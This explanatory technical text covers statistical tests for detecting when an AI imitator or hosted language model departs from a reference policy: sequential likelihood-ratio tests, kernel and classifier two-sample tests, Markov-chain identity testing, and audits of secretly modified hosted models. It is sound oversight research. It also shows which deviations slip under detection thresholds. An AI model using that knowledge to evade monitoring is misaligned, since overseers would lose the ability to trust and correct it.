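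The one-sided test comes very close to this limit. Its log ratio is between ln 20 and ln 22 when it stops, so it takes between 598 and 617 decisions on average. Wald's two-sided test can be faster, averaging 530 decisions, because it misses the imitator 5% of the time and therefore needs less divergence, about 2.65 nats.

Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to one in a million raises the minimum from about 600 decisions to about 2,760.

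Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove the limit for independent observations and for null hypotheses that contain many distributions, where the relevant divergence is to the nearest one. When choices depend on the history, the same argument applies to the total divergence accumulated before the test stops. If an imitator's gap shrinks like 0.2/t, this total never exceeds 0.134 nats, so no test with a 5% false alarm rate is certain to detect it.

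### When the imitator's probabilities are unknown

An overseer who can compute the teacher's probabilities but not the imitator's can still check whether the agent's actions are improbable for the teacher. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) scores each action by one minus its probability under the assumed policy. The method keeps a running total of these errors, reduces it at each step to allow for ordinary randomness, and reports a change of policy when the total passes a preset threshold. It is quick to compute, but it can miss an agent whose action probabilities differ from the teacher's. In the running example, the teacher gives both actions a probability of 0.50, so every choice has an error of 0.50 and the total is the same whichever action the agent prefers.

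A likelihood ratio needs a specific alternative, but the alternative does not have to be right. The false alarm rate stays within α whatever policy the overseer puts in the numerator, because the proof of Ville's inequality only requires its probabilities to add up to 1. A wrong guess costs speed. The log ratio's average rise per decision is

KL(agent, teacher) − KL(agent, guess),

so it tends to rise only if the agent is closer to the guess than to the teacher.

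Suppose the overseer guesses 0.55 and the imitator picks A with probability 0.53. The log ratio then rises by an average of 0.0018 − 0.0008 = 0.0010 nats per decision, and the alarm takes about 3,000 decisions instead of the roughly 1,660 it would take if the overseer had guessed 0.53. If the imitator picks A with probability 0.52, the ratio tends to fall, and nearly half of all runs never raise an alarm.

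**Averaging over candidates.** The overseer can list several possible imitators, compute a likelihood ratio for each, and use a weighted average of the ratios. The test is still valid because a weighted average of fair bets is also a fair bet. If the true imitator is on the list with weight w, the average is always at least w times that imitator's ratio. That ratio therefore has to reach at most 1/(αw) instead of 1/α, which requires up to ln(1/w) additional nats of evidence.

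With equal weights on 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60, the test needs at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of extra evidence. The average number of decisions needed to catch an imitator at 0.55 rises from about 610 to at most about 890, but the overseer can now also catch an imitator at 0.45.

The overseer must average the complete ratios, not the multipliers for each decision. With equal weights on 0.45 and 0.55, the multipliers for an A are 0.9 and 1.1, which average to 1, and the same is true for a B. Averaging at each step would therefore never produce any evidence.

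The overseer can instead estimate the imitator's policy during the test. Before each choice, the overseer estimates the probability of A with a simple rule: (number of As so far + ½)/(number of choices so far + 1). If seven of the first ten choices were A, the estimate for the eleventh is 7.5/11, or about 0.68. The overseer uses this estimate as the imitator's probability in the next multiplier. The odds remain fair because the estimate depends only on earlier choices.

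The ratio often falls at first because the early estimates are poor. After n choices, its logarithm is on average about ½ ln n − 0.27 nats lower than it would be if the agent's action probabilities were known. In the running example, this difference is a little over 3 nats by the time of the alarm, which roughly doubles the number of decisions needed to reach it.

The test needs many more decisions when the overseer has many probabilities to learn. Suppose the hospital robot passes 50 junctions equally often, and at each one the imitator's probability of turning left is 0.05 above or below the operator's. An overseer who knows the directions of these differences needs about 600 decisions in total, while one who learns each junction separately needs about 600 at every junction, or 30,000 in total. Looking for a pattern first is therefore worthwhile, for instance by adding to the list of candidates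 an imitator that favours left turns everywhere.

*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) uses a learning rule with a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence of choices. Each A scores +1 and each B scores −1. The overseer multiplies the evidence by (1 + stake × score) after each choice and adjusts the stake based on past results. A constant stake of 0.1 would give the familiar multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9. After n choices with an average score of m, the evidence is at least exp(nm²/8 − ln n). For an average score of 0.1, this bound guarantees an alarm by about 9,750 choices, though the alarm would usually come much earlier.

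An overseer may want a test that catches every imitator that differs from the teacher, however slightly. Agrawal and colleagues show that, as the imitators get closer to the teacher, any such test must average at least of the order of (1/KL) × ln ln(1/KL) decisions for most of them. The ln ln factor grows very slowly, from about 1.7 for an imitator at 0.55 to 2.6 for one at 0.501, so most of the difficulty in detecting tiny differences still comes from the small KL divergence.

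### Checking players in a game

*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) applies the one-sided test to stochastic games, in which several agents act at once and their joint actions affect both their rewards and the next state. An observer might want to know whether the players are in equilibrium, meaning that none of them could do better by changing only their own policy. Checking this directly would require knowing what would have happened if the players had acted differently. Gauthier and colleagues therefore test compliance, meaning that each player follows a specified policy.

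Each player has a separate likelihood ratio. With n players, a threshold of n/α keeps the probability of any false alarm within α. For three players and a 5% limit, the threshold is 60, compared with 20 for one player. This raises the log threshold by 1.1 nats, which would take about 220 more decisions to reach in the running example.

Their bound on the average detection time for a deviating player is

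(ln(threshold) + C) / average KL per decision,

where C is the largest amount by which a single action can change the log ratio. The average KL weights each state by how often the game visits it in the long run under the deviating policies. The theorem assumes that this long-run distribution is unique and that the game starts in it. The specified policy must also give some probability to every action that the deviating player might take.

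These conditions are not quite enough, because the proof treats each new state as a fresh draw from the long-run distribution, while in most games the next state depends on the current one. Suppose the hospital robot changes wings with probability 1 in 10,000 at each decision, and the two policies differ only in the west wing, as in the running example. The robot spends half its time there, so the average KL is 0.0025 nats and the bound is about 1,240 decisions. But half of the histories start in the east wing, where the robot stays for 10,000 decisions on average and its actions provide no evidence about which policy it follows. The average detection time is therefore at least 5,000 decisions.

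The bound is more reliable when the game moves quickly between states. Waiting times also matter less as α gets smaller, because the test then has to run longer anyway. Agrawal and colleagues mention that Sethi and colleagues proved matching upper and lower limits for this case in Markov chains that keep returning to every state.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the method on a simple soccer game, in which an attacker carries a ball across a grid of 20 cells past a defender whose moves fail a quarter of the time. For the specified policy, they computed an equilibrium and smoothed it so that each of the five actions had a probability of at least 1%. Without the smoothing, the ratio would become infinite as soon as the attacker took an action that had zero probability under the policy.

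The deviating attacker mixed this policy with a timid one, which shifted 90% of the probability of advancing onto retreating or waiting. The timid policy's share, ε, ranged from 0.05 to 0.5, with 150 runs for each value and a threshold of 20. As ε increased, average detection time fell roughly in proportion to 1/ε², the same inverse-square rule as for fixed-length tests.

The reason is that, for small ε, the KL divergence of one decision is about

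(ε²/2) × sum over actions of (timid − specified)² / specified.

The terms proportional to ε cancel because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The approximation is poor for larger deviations. In an open position from the published game log, the specified policy advances with probability 0.96 and the timid one with probability about 0.10. The exact divergence there grows about 36-fold as ε rises from 0.05 to 0.5, while the square rule predicts 100-fold growth. The theoretical curve was also fixed to match the result at 0.5, so the comparison tests the curve's shape but not its height.

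In another experiment, the observer did not know the size of the deviation. Three predators chased a prey on a grid of 100 cells. The specified policy was to pick each of five moves with probability 0.2, but one predator mixed this with a policy of moving toward the prey. The observer averaged the likelihood ratios for five possible shares of the chasing policy, from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows this average over the course of one run where the true share was 0.6.

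| Move | Action | Ratio after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Down | 1.59 |
| 2 | Right | 2.71 |
| 3 | Right | 4.97 |
| 4 | Down | 9.48 |
| 5 | Stay | 4.34 |
| 6 | Right | 8.04 |
| 7 | Right | 15.38 |
| 8 | Right | 30.20 |
| 9 | Up | 8.37 |
| 10 | Stay | 4.47 |

The ratio passes 20 at the eighth move, and the observer raises the alarm. Two moves later the ratio is back below 5, but the alarm stands, because Ville's inequality limits the probability that the ratio ever reaches 20. An observer who had planned to look only once, after the tenth move, would have raised no alarm.

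Gauthier and colleagues report that detection times followed the 1/ε² rule here too, for true shares from 0.05 to 0.8. The result at 0.05 is weak evidence for the rule because the smallest share on the observer's list was 0.1, and a ratio built for 0.1 hardly drifts upwards when the true share is half that. Similarly, the ratio in a test built for 0.55 does not tend to grow when the agent is at 0.525. To catch smaller deviations, the observer would have to add smaller shares to the list.

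### An audit of language models

Companies that host openly published language models often charge by the token, so they can earn more by secretly modifying a model to give longer answers. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies how an outside auditor could detect this. The auditor has the published model, which serves as the teacher, and can compute the probability it gives to any text. The auditor does not have the modified model but can guess what the company would want from it.

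The auditor therefore trains a copy of the published model to give longer answers and uses that copy as the alternative. Each time the hosted model completes the prompt "Once upon a time", the auditor adds up the log probabilities of the completion's tokens under the copy and under the published model, then subtracts the published model's total from the copy's. The auditor flags the service when the running sum of these differences passes ln 20.

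Harris and colleagues compared this test with two others. One used the actual modified model as the alternative, which a real auditor could not do. The other averaged over a range of copies trained with different penalties for departing from the published model. They tried the tests on Qwen3-8B and on three modified versions of the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, which differed in a training setting called the margin. The table gives the average number of completions before an alarm, with the false alarm rate in brackets. Each figure comes from 100 trials.

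| Model | Actual modified model | Auditor's own copy | Average over copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 (0%) | 1.08 (0%) | 1.02 (9%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, margin 0.01 | 2.49 (4%) | 6.61 (6%) | 20.36 (20%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, margin 0.1 | 1.89 (3%) | 5.31 (1%) | 9.47 (15%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, margin 0.2 | 1.75 (4%) | 4.40 (3%) | 6.23 (9%) |

A single completion can reach the threshold because it may contain hundreds of choices. For example, 600 tokens are enough if each contributes 0.005 nats, as each choice does in the running example.

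Testing with the auditor's own copy took more completions than testing with the actual modified model, but still fewer than seven. Real audits may be harder, because the auditor in the experiment knew the company's goal and trained the copy with the same method and computing budget. All of the completions also came from a single prompt.

The false alarm rates in the last column are puzzling because a weighted average of likelihood ratios obeys Ville's inequality, so its false alarm rate should also be at most 5%. Chance could explain nine false alarms in 100 trials, but not 15 or 20. Harris and colleagues do not explain the excess. The probabilities used for scoring may not have exactly matched those used to sample the published model's text. Even small mismatches at each token can add up over a long completion, and the bets are then no longer fair.

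An auditor can check for this by first running the whole procedure on text from the published model. At a 5% limit, 100 runs should produce about five false alarms at most, and more than ten would be a clear sign of a problem with the probabilities. The check and the test both require the published model's token probabilities, so an auditor who can see only text has to compare samples instead.

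## Running the test when the teacher is known only from recorded behaviour

When the teacher is a person or a closed language model, the overseer has to collect samples of behaviour from the teacher and the agent, and check whether both could have come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Its null hypothesis is that the agent produces each history with the same probability as the teacher.

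The test needs more data when the overseer has to estimate the teacher's behaviour. In the running example, an overseer who knows both policies needs about 1,080 of the agent's choices for error rates of 5%. An overseer who has only samples needs about 2,160 choices from the agent and as many from the teacher, because chance now affects both sides of the comparison.

### Episodes as the unit of evidence

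These figures assume that choices are independent, which is rarely true within an episode. Suppose the hospital operator turns left with probability 0.6 on some days and 0.4 on others, with both kinds of day equally common. Suppose also that an imitator copies this pattern perfectly. The overseer records each of them for ten days, at 100 turns a day.

The two shares of left turns differ by more than 0.044 about 38% of the time, because one agent may happen to have more left-leaning days than the other. If all the turns were independent, the shares would differ by that much only 5% of the time. An overseer who treated the 1,000 turns as independent would therefore reject a perfect imitator in more than a third of tests. Recording more turns per day would make this worse, while recording more days would help.

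The days are independent of one another, so they are the proper units, as are deliveries, conversations and any other episodes that start afresh.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test uses whole episodes and needs no formula for how they vary. The small example below uses four deliveries from each agent.

1. The overseer chooses a statistic that measures how different the two groups are. Here it is the difference between the average numbers of left turns.
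2. The operator's deliveries contain 8, 9, 10 and 11 left turns, and the agent's contain 11, 12, 13 and 14. The averages are 9.5 and 12.5, so the difference is 3.
3. If both agents have the same distribution, the labels "operator" and "agent" mean nothing, and all 70 ways of dividing the eight deliveries into two groups of four are equally likely. The overseer computes the difference for each.
4. Four of the 70 divisions give a difference of at least 3 in either direction. The p-value is 4/70, or 0.057, which just misses a 5% limit.

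With three deliveries from each agent, there would be only 20 ways to divide the six deliveries between the two agents. The smallest possible p-value would be 2/20, so no result could be significant at the 5% level.

*Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces the exact false alarm rate of such a test to exchangeability, which means that reordering the pooled sample does not change its distribution when the null hypothesis is true. Larger samples have too many divisions to list, so the overseer tries a random selection of them. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), a study of bacterial communities, gives the usual formula:

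p-value = (number of shuffles at least as extreme as the real division + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

The added 1 stands for the real division. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

The overseer must move whole episodes between the groups, since shuffling individual turns would cause the same false alarms as in the example of the operator's days. If both agents carried out the same list of deliveries, the overseer should swap labels only between matching deliveries. With these precautions, the false alarm rate stays within its limit whatever statistic the overseer picks in advance, but the miss rate depends heavily on that choice.

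### Counting actions in each situation

When the same situations come up again and again, the overseer can compare what the two agents do in each of them.

1. For every situation, count how often each agent took each action.
2. Square the difference between the two agents' shares and divide it by the variance that chance alone would produce.
3. Add up the results over all situations.
4. Shuffle the episodes to find out how large the total would be if the agents were the same.

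In the earlier example of 50 junctions, the imitator's rate is 0.05 above or below the operator's 0.50 at each one. If turns at a junction are independent, the total across junctions reveals the difference with 5% error rates after each agent has visited each junction about 170 times, or roughly 8,600 turns per agent. An overseer who tested a single junction would need about 2,600 visits to it. The total needs fewer visits per junction because it shows that the agents differ somewhere without showing where.

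*AgentProv* (2026) uses a count test to audit companies that sell access to tool-using AI agents. The auditor sends requests from a fixed set of templates and classifies the option the agent picks each time. The test statistic is the sum of the squared differences between the reference agent's choice frequencies and those of the suspect service. With enough samples, the test detects any difference in tool choice on the templates, but it doesn't cover other kinds of requests.

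### Measuring the similarity of whole episodes

Counting fails when situations hardly ever repeat, as in conversation. A kernel test avoids the problem by giving every pair of episodes a similarity score, called a kernel. Its statistic is

average similarity within the teacher's episodes + average similarity within the agent's episodes − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

If both groups come from the same distribution, episodes are on average as similar across groups as within them, so the result is close to zero. It estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD (some papers use the name for its square root). As before, shuffling the labels gives the threshold.

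The choice of kernel determines which differences affect the statistic. A kernel that gives 1 to identical episodes and 0 to all others turns the test into a count test, with each possible episode as a category. Statisticians call a kernel characteristic if it can detect any difference in principle, as this one can, but it may need an enormous sample. The statistic is always zero when no episode repeats. A delivery with 20 two-way turns has about a million possible sequences, so 250 deliveries by an agent that turns at random would contain a repeated sequence only about 3% of the time.

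The Hamming kernel is less demanding. It counts the positions at which two episodes have the same action, so it gives useful scores even when no two episodes are identical. But the chance that two independent episodes match at a given position depends only on how often each action occurs there. The MMD is therefore the sum, over all positions and actions, of the squared difference between the two agents' probabilities. The earlier teacher who tends to repeat its choices and the imitator who tosses a coin both pick A half of the time at every position. Their Hamming MMD is zero, so no amount of data will separate them. A kernel that counts matching pairs of neighbouring choices would separate them.

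### Training a classifier to tell the agents apart

Instead of choosing a measure of similarity, the overseer can train a classifier to find the differences.

1. Collect equal numbers of episodes from the teacher and the agent, and divide them at random into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train the classifier to label the training episodes.
3. Measure its accuracy on the held-out episodes, which it has never encountered.
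4. Check whether that accuracy is higher than guessing would explain.

The best possible guesser is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2, as in the guessing game that Daskalakis and colleagues describe, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of episodes. No classifier can do better, so

TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1.

If a classifier labels 120 of 200 held-out episodes correctly, its measured accuracy is 0.60 and the distance is estimated to be at least 0.20. Allowing for chance, the overseer can be 95% confident that the true accuracy is at least 0.54 and the distance at least 0.09. Accuracy on the training episodes can't be used for these estimates, because a flexible classifier can memorise those episodes.

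The formula gives only a lower limit. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.50 has failed to find a difference, but another might succeed.

Generative adversarial imitation learning trains the imitator against a classifier called the discriminator. If the discriminator ends up no better than chance at telling the imitator from the teacher, that is a sign that training worked as intended. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, point out that the discriminator is usually a neural network of limited power. The imitator therefore learns to remove only the differences that such a network can represent. A simpler set of discriminators makes it more likely that a match on the training data will carry over to new data, but it also leaves more differences undetected.

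The overseer should train a fresh classifier, preferably of a different design, on new episodes. The classifier should receive whole histories, because the usual discriminator evaluates only single pairs of situation and action.

A classifier's output can also be used to estimate the likelihood ratio. If a well-calibrated classifier, trained on equal numbers of episodes from each agent, gives an episode an 80% chance of coming from the imitator, the estimated ratio is 0.80/0.20 = 4. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to predict which runs of an AI agent will fail. It trains a separate classifier for each step of a run, so that it can flag a likely failure before the run ends.

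An estimated ratio does not have the guarantee of a true one, so the method does not rely on the usual threshold of 1/α. Instead, it sets the threshold from the highest ratio reached in each of a separate set of successful runs. At least 59 such runs are needed to be 95% sure that the false alarm rate is at most 5%. In the experiments, a few hundred labelled runs were enough to control false alarms and catch more failures than the alternatives. An overseer could adapt the method by using the teacher's episodes in place of the successful runs.

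### Testing with a single long history

Some agents never restart, so the overseer has one long history and no episodes to shuffle. Theorists have studied this problem for Markov chains, where the tester knows a reference chain exactly, observes one history from an unknown chain, and has to decide whether the two are identical or differ by at least ε. For an overseer, the reference chain is the teacher acting in its environment. Treating it as known is reasonable only if the teacher's record is much longer than the agent's.

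The actions recorded on successive visits to a state can be a biased sample, because the number of visits depends on which actions were taken. If the robot returned to a junction many times within an hour, for example, it probably took the short corridor each time. The overseer can wait between observations until the chain's current state barely depends on its earlier one, which takes a period called the mixing time, but this discards most of the history.

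Daskalakis and colleagues found a better way to extract independent samples.

1. Before reading the history, draw states at random and count how often each comes up. These counts are quotas.
2. Go through the history and write down the move that follows each visit to a state, until that state's quota is full. Ignore later visits.
3. If the history ends before every quota is full, reject the null hypothesis, because the reference chain would almost certainly have filled them.
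4. Otherwise, apply a standard test for independent samples to the recorded moves.

The moves are independent because the tester fixed the quotas in advance and each move depends only on the state before it. The method works for symmetric chains, in which a move from one state to another is as likely as the reverse. For n states, it needs a history of about n/ε steps plus the hitting time, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The hitting time is the average number of steps to reach one state from another, for the slowest pair. Here ε is one minus the eigenvalue that measures how slowly evidence about the two chains builds up. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove that in the worst case every method needs at least a constant times n/ε steps.

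The hitting time can be very long if some states are hard to reach. *Testing Markov Chains Without Hitting* (Cherapanamjeri and Bartlett, 2019) removes it from the bound. The method divides the states into groups that are well connected internally but poorly connected to the rest, and runs the test within any group that the history visits often enough. If the robot spends months in the east wing, its behaviour there can be enough to tell whether it is the imitator. The drawback is that the bound is about n/ε⁴ steps, which is large when ε is small. For the teacher who repeats its choices and the imitator who tosses a coin, ε is 0.00125, so 1/ε is 800 and 1/ε⁴ is about 400 billion. For differences this small, the older method is better unless the hitting time is enormous.

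*Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) uses a stricter distance, under which two chains differ by ε if the probabilities of their next moves differ by ε in even one state. The test first checks that the number of visits to each state is within 50% of the number expected from the reference chain, then compares the moves from each state separately. The reference chain must be able to reach every state from every other and must not cycle with a fixed period, but the unknown chain can be of any kind.

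| Source | Chains allowed | Steps needed, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Both symmetric | Hitting time + n/ε |
| Cherapanamjeri and Bartlett | Both symmetric | n/ε⁴ |
| Wolfer and Kontorovich | Any unknown chain | (1/share of time in the rarest state) × the larger of √n/ε² and the mixing time |

*Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains* (Fried and Wolfer, 2021) extends the approach of Cherapanamjeri and Bartlett to reversible chains, which include random walks on networks. The test requires that the two chains spend nearly the same share of their time in each state. If the tester also knows that both chains mix quickly, taking one pair of successive states per mixing time is enough.

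These bounds grow at different rates as the number of states increases. With fast mixing, equally common states and ε = 0.1, the bound of Wolfer and Kontorovich is on the order of 100,000 steps for 100 states and 100 million steps for 10,000 states. This is a thousandfold increase, while the term n/ε grows only a hundredfold. The stricter test needs more steps because it has to detect a difference that exists in only one state, even if the agent rarely visits that state.

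The number of states also grows with the agent's memory. If an agent chooses between two actions and its next choice may depend on its last 20, there are about a million states. Wolfer and Kontorovich give a sharper bound for cases like this, where each state can lead to only two others. When the teacher tosses a fair coin for every choice and ε is 0.1, the bound is about 150 million decisions. Each further choice that the agent might remember doubles this number.

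### The price of a tolerance

Testing still takes fewer samples than learning the unknown chain. For independent samples with k possible outcomes, learning the distribution to within ε takes about k/ε² samples, but testing whether it equals a known distribution takes only about √k/ε². The square root comes from counting repeats. If all k outcomes are equally likely, repeats start to appear after about √k samples, and an uneven distribution produces more of them. The bound of Daskalakis and colleagues follows the same rule, since a chain with n states has n² possible moves and the square root of n² is n.

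The saving in samples largely disappears when the overseer wants to accept small differences. A tolerant test must accept every distribution within a set distance of the teacher's and reject every distribution beyond a second, larger distance. Gregory and Paul Valiant showed in 2011 that, for fixed distances, this takes a number of samples proportional to k/log k, where k is the number of possible outcomes. That is nearly linear in k. For a million outcomes, √k is 1,000 and k/ln k is about 72,000.

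Counting repeats no longer works because a harmless difference can produce more of them than a serious one. Suppose the teacher picks evenly among a million outcomes. An imitator that gives one outcome a probability of 1% and spreads the rest evenly has a total variation distance of 0.01 from the teacher, but two of its choices are about a hundred times as likely to match as two of the teacher's. An imitator that picks evenly among half of the outcomes and never uses the others has a distance of 0.50, but its choices are just twice as likely to match as the teacher's. To rank these two imitators correctly, the overseer has to learn much more about the individual probabilities.

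*A Geometric Reduction Approach for Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Watanabe, 2023) describes tolerant testing of Markov chains as an open problem, even when the chains are symmetric. An overseer who needs to allow for small differences can avoid most of the extra data this requires by comparing a few summary scores instead of whole histories, but the test then supports claims only about those scores.

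### Audits of language models from samples

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used kernel tests to check whether companies hosting published language models had altered them. Each completion of a prompt is an independent episode, and the kernel compares only completions of the same prompt.

The researchers first tested models they had altered themselves. The prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, with completions of at most 50 tokens. The alterations were three kinds of reduced numerical precision and a watermark, which slightly changes word choice so that a company can later recognise its own text. With an average of ten completions per prompt from each model, or 250 per model, the Hamming kernel detected the altered model in a median of 77.4% of tests, at a false alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker against the mildest reduction in precision.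 The exact-match kernel lost power quickly as completions got longer, as expected, since long completions rarely repeat.

The Hamming test also detected further training on only 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the model had trained on computer code and the test used Wikipedia. When Gao and colleagues compared different models' outputs character by character instead of token by token, the test always told the models apart, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it succeeded about 75% of the time.

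They then audited 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, each offering one of four Llama models. They counted a service as different only if its output differed both from the full-precision model and from a version at a commonly accepted lower precision. Eleven services failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which comes from a different developer.

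A failed audit did not always mean worse performance. Across pairs of services, differences in accuracy on a programming test explained about 39% of the variation in MMD. Some pairs had similarly low accuracy but very different output, with one writing incorrect code and the other nonsense.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test a narrower claim and allow a tolerance. A scoring program rates each answer between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity, and the test compares only the distributions of these scores. Both models answer the same prompts. After each answer, the auditor multiplies the evidence by

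(1 + φ(original's score) − φ(new model's score)) / exp(ε),

where φ is a small neural network, trained only on earlier answers to tell the two models' scores apart, and ε is the tolerance. The distance between the models is the largest average value of φ(original's score) − φ(new model's score) that any allowed network can produce. If that distance is at most ε, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1. The evidence is therefore an e-process, and the auditor may stop at any time.

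Richter and colleagues set the test's tolerance to zero and compared three models with versions whose safety training they had removed to varying degrees. Using up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama-3 in almost 80% of runs. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

They next set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only Llama-3's sampling settings. The test flagged all five versions they had trained further on unrelated tasks, in every one of 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. When they raised the tolerance towards a version's true distance, the detection rate fell, as expected. In a separate comparison of translation quality, about 100 samples were nearly always enough to distinguish Llama-3 from a much better translator.

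The test can allow this tolerance because it reduces each answer to one number. That number is a toxicity score, so a model could change its style, opinions or factual accuracy without affecting it. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed to find a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour only in response to a rare trigger.

An auditor who has a trusted copy of the model can use its token probabilities as well as its samples. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one completion per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the copy. The auditor scores each completion by how highly the copy ranks its tokens, then notes where the service's completion falls among the copy's. If the service runs the same model, every position is equally likely, so positions that cluster over many prompts reveal a difference.

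### Human judges

A person who reads a record and decides who produced it is also carrying out a test, and an overseer can measure that person's error rates. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) measured such error rates in *Judging the Judges*, using a version of the Turing test, in which people try to tell a human from a machine in conversation. University students held 616 text conversations of up to five minutes, 395 with a machine and 221 with another student. Most of the machines were GPT-4o instructed to adopt a particular persona. Another 50 participants then judged transcripts of the conversations.

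| Judges | Humans correctly identified | Machines correctly identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took part in the conversation | 71% | 60% | 64% |
| Read the transcript | 73% | 53% | 60% |

The two groups did not differ statistically significantly in accuracy, so asking one's own questions gave at most a small advantage. Judges did not improve with practice, and those who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than the rest.

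Taken at face value, these rates also limit how alike the humans and the machines can be. The readers' false alarm rate was 27% and their miss rate 47%, which add up to 0.74, so by Le Cam's bound the total variation distance between the two sets of transcripts is at least about 0.26. This estimate is less precise than one from 2,500 independent verdicts would be. Each transcript had about four readers and each reader judged 50 transcripts, so the verdicts, like the turns in a single delivery, are not independent.

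One GPT-4o persona, which wrote informally and made spelling mistakes, convinced readers that it was human 84% of the time. Real humans convinced them 73% of the time, and the difference was statistically significant. This is strong evidence that a machine can seem human, as Rathi and colleagues say, but it is also evidence that the persona is not equivalent to a human, because a perfect imitator would pass for human exactly as often as humans do. An overseer could reverse the readers' verdicts and flag every witness they judged human. This would catch the persona 84% of the time and falsely flag real humans 73% of the time, which is a poor test but better than guessing.

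A difference that people miss may still be easy for a trained classifier to find. Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, compared people with AI models on six tasks, including captioning images, associating words and predicting where people look in a picture. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?*, a summary of the study's 2025 version, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges took part in 72,191 tests. In word association, human judges recognised 47% of the machines' responses, while a simple trained classifier recognised 91%. (To turn the classifier's result into a limit on the total variation distance, one would also need to know how many human responses it wrongly flagged.)

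An AI judge can be less accurate than a person. When Rathi and colleagues gave their transcripts to GPT-4o, it was significantly less accurate than the human readers. GPT-4o had only instructions, whereas the classifiers in the other study had learned from labelled examples of both kinds of response. An overseer who has recorded episodes from the teacher and the imitator should train a classifier on them before concluding from human verdicts that the two are alike.

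## Choosing the situations in which the imitator is observed

Like every other test, a classifier trained on recorded episodes can find only the differences that appear in those episodes. If the imitator differs from its teacher only when a fire alarm sounds, and no alarm sounds during the recording, the recording contains no evidence of that difference. The overseer therefore has to decide where the test situations should come from.

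### Records, live runs and staged situations

Suppose the hospital robot strays into a loading bay about once every 1,000 decisions, whether the operator or the imitator is steering. In the bay, the operator turns back with probability 0.9 at each decision. The imitator turns back with probability 0.1, so it tends to wander around there. Everywhere else the two behave identically.

The tester can replay the operator's records and ask the imitator, at each point, what it would do next. This is safe because the imitator never controls the robot, and it takes little work because the records already contain the operator's choices. But the operator leaves the bay almost at once, so only about 110 of every 100,000 recorded decisions take place there.

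If the imitator steers instead, it makes about ten decisions in the bay on each visit, or about 990 in every 100,000. These are the situations it would meet in use, and the chain rule averages over them. But the operator then has to spend time specifying what she would have done at each decision, and the tester has to let an untested agent drive around a hospital.

The tester can also start the robot in the bay every time, so that every trial is informative, but must know beforehand that the bay is worth testing. The tester also can't learn from these trials how often the difference would matter in use, because the tester, not the hospital, decided how often the robot was in the bay.

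### How small errors compound

An imitator that does well on its teacher's records can still do badly when it acts by itself. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can compound, so the upper bound on how far the imitator falls short of its teacher grows with the square of the task's length.

Suppose the operator always takes the correct turn in a delivery of 20 turns, and the imitator picks a wrong turn 1% of the time at points on her route. A tester who checks the imitator at the points in her records finds an average of 0.2 wrong turns per delivery. If the imitator steers, and every turn after its first mistake is also wrong, the average is 2.0. For a delivery of 40 turns, the average doubles to 0.4 when the tester uses her records, but rises to 7.2 when the imitator steers.

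An error rate of ε on the teacher's situations can raise the total loss over T steps by as much as T²ε, if the loss at each step is at most 1. Ross and colleagues point out that some tasks do show this quadratic growth, and cite Kääriäinen's example of a learner that continues a sequence. Suppose the sequence should alternate between A and B, and the learner fails to switch letters 1% of the time. If the tester always supplies the correct previous letter, the learner averages one mistake in 100 letters. If the learner continues from its own letters, it averages about 29, because one failure makes every later letter wrong until another failure puts the sequence right again.

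An overseer who sets a tolerance must therefore specify whose histories it applies to. If the limit is 0.5 wrong turns per delivery, the lost robot passes when tested on the operator's records, with 0.2, but fails when it steers, with 2.0.

Measuring the error rate on the imitator's own histories gives a better guarantee. Ross and colleagues show that the extra loss is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the operator could always recover from a mistake with a loss of three turns, an error rate of 1% over 20 turns would add a loss of at most 0.6 turns.

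Compounding matters less if the overseer only wants to know whether the two policies differ, because the first wrong turn comes equally soon in both kinds of record. An imitator that matched the teacher's probabilities exactly on her route would leave it no more often than she does. Its behaviour off the route matters when the match is only approximate, or when something else moves the robot off the route, such as a porter pushing it aside.

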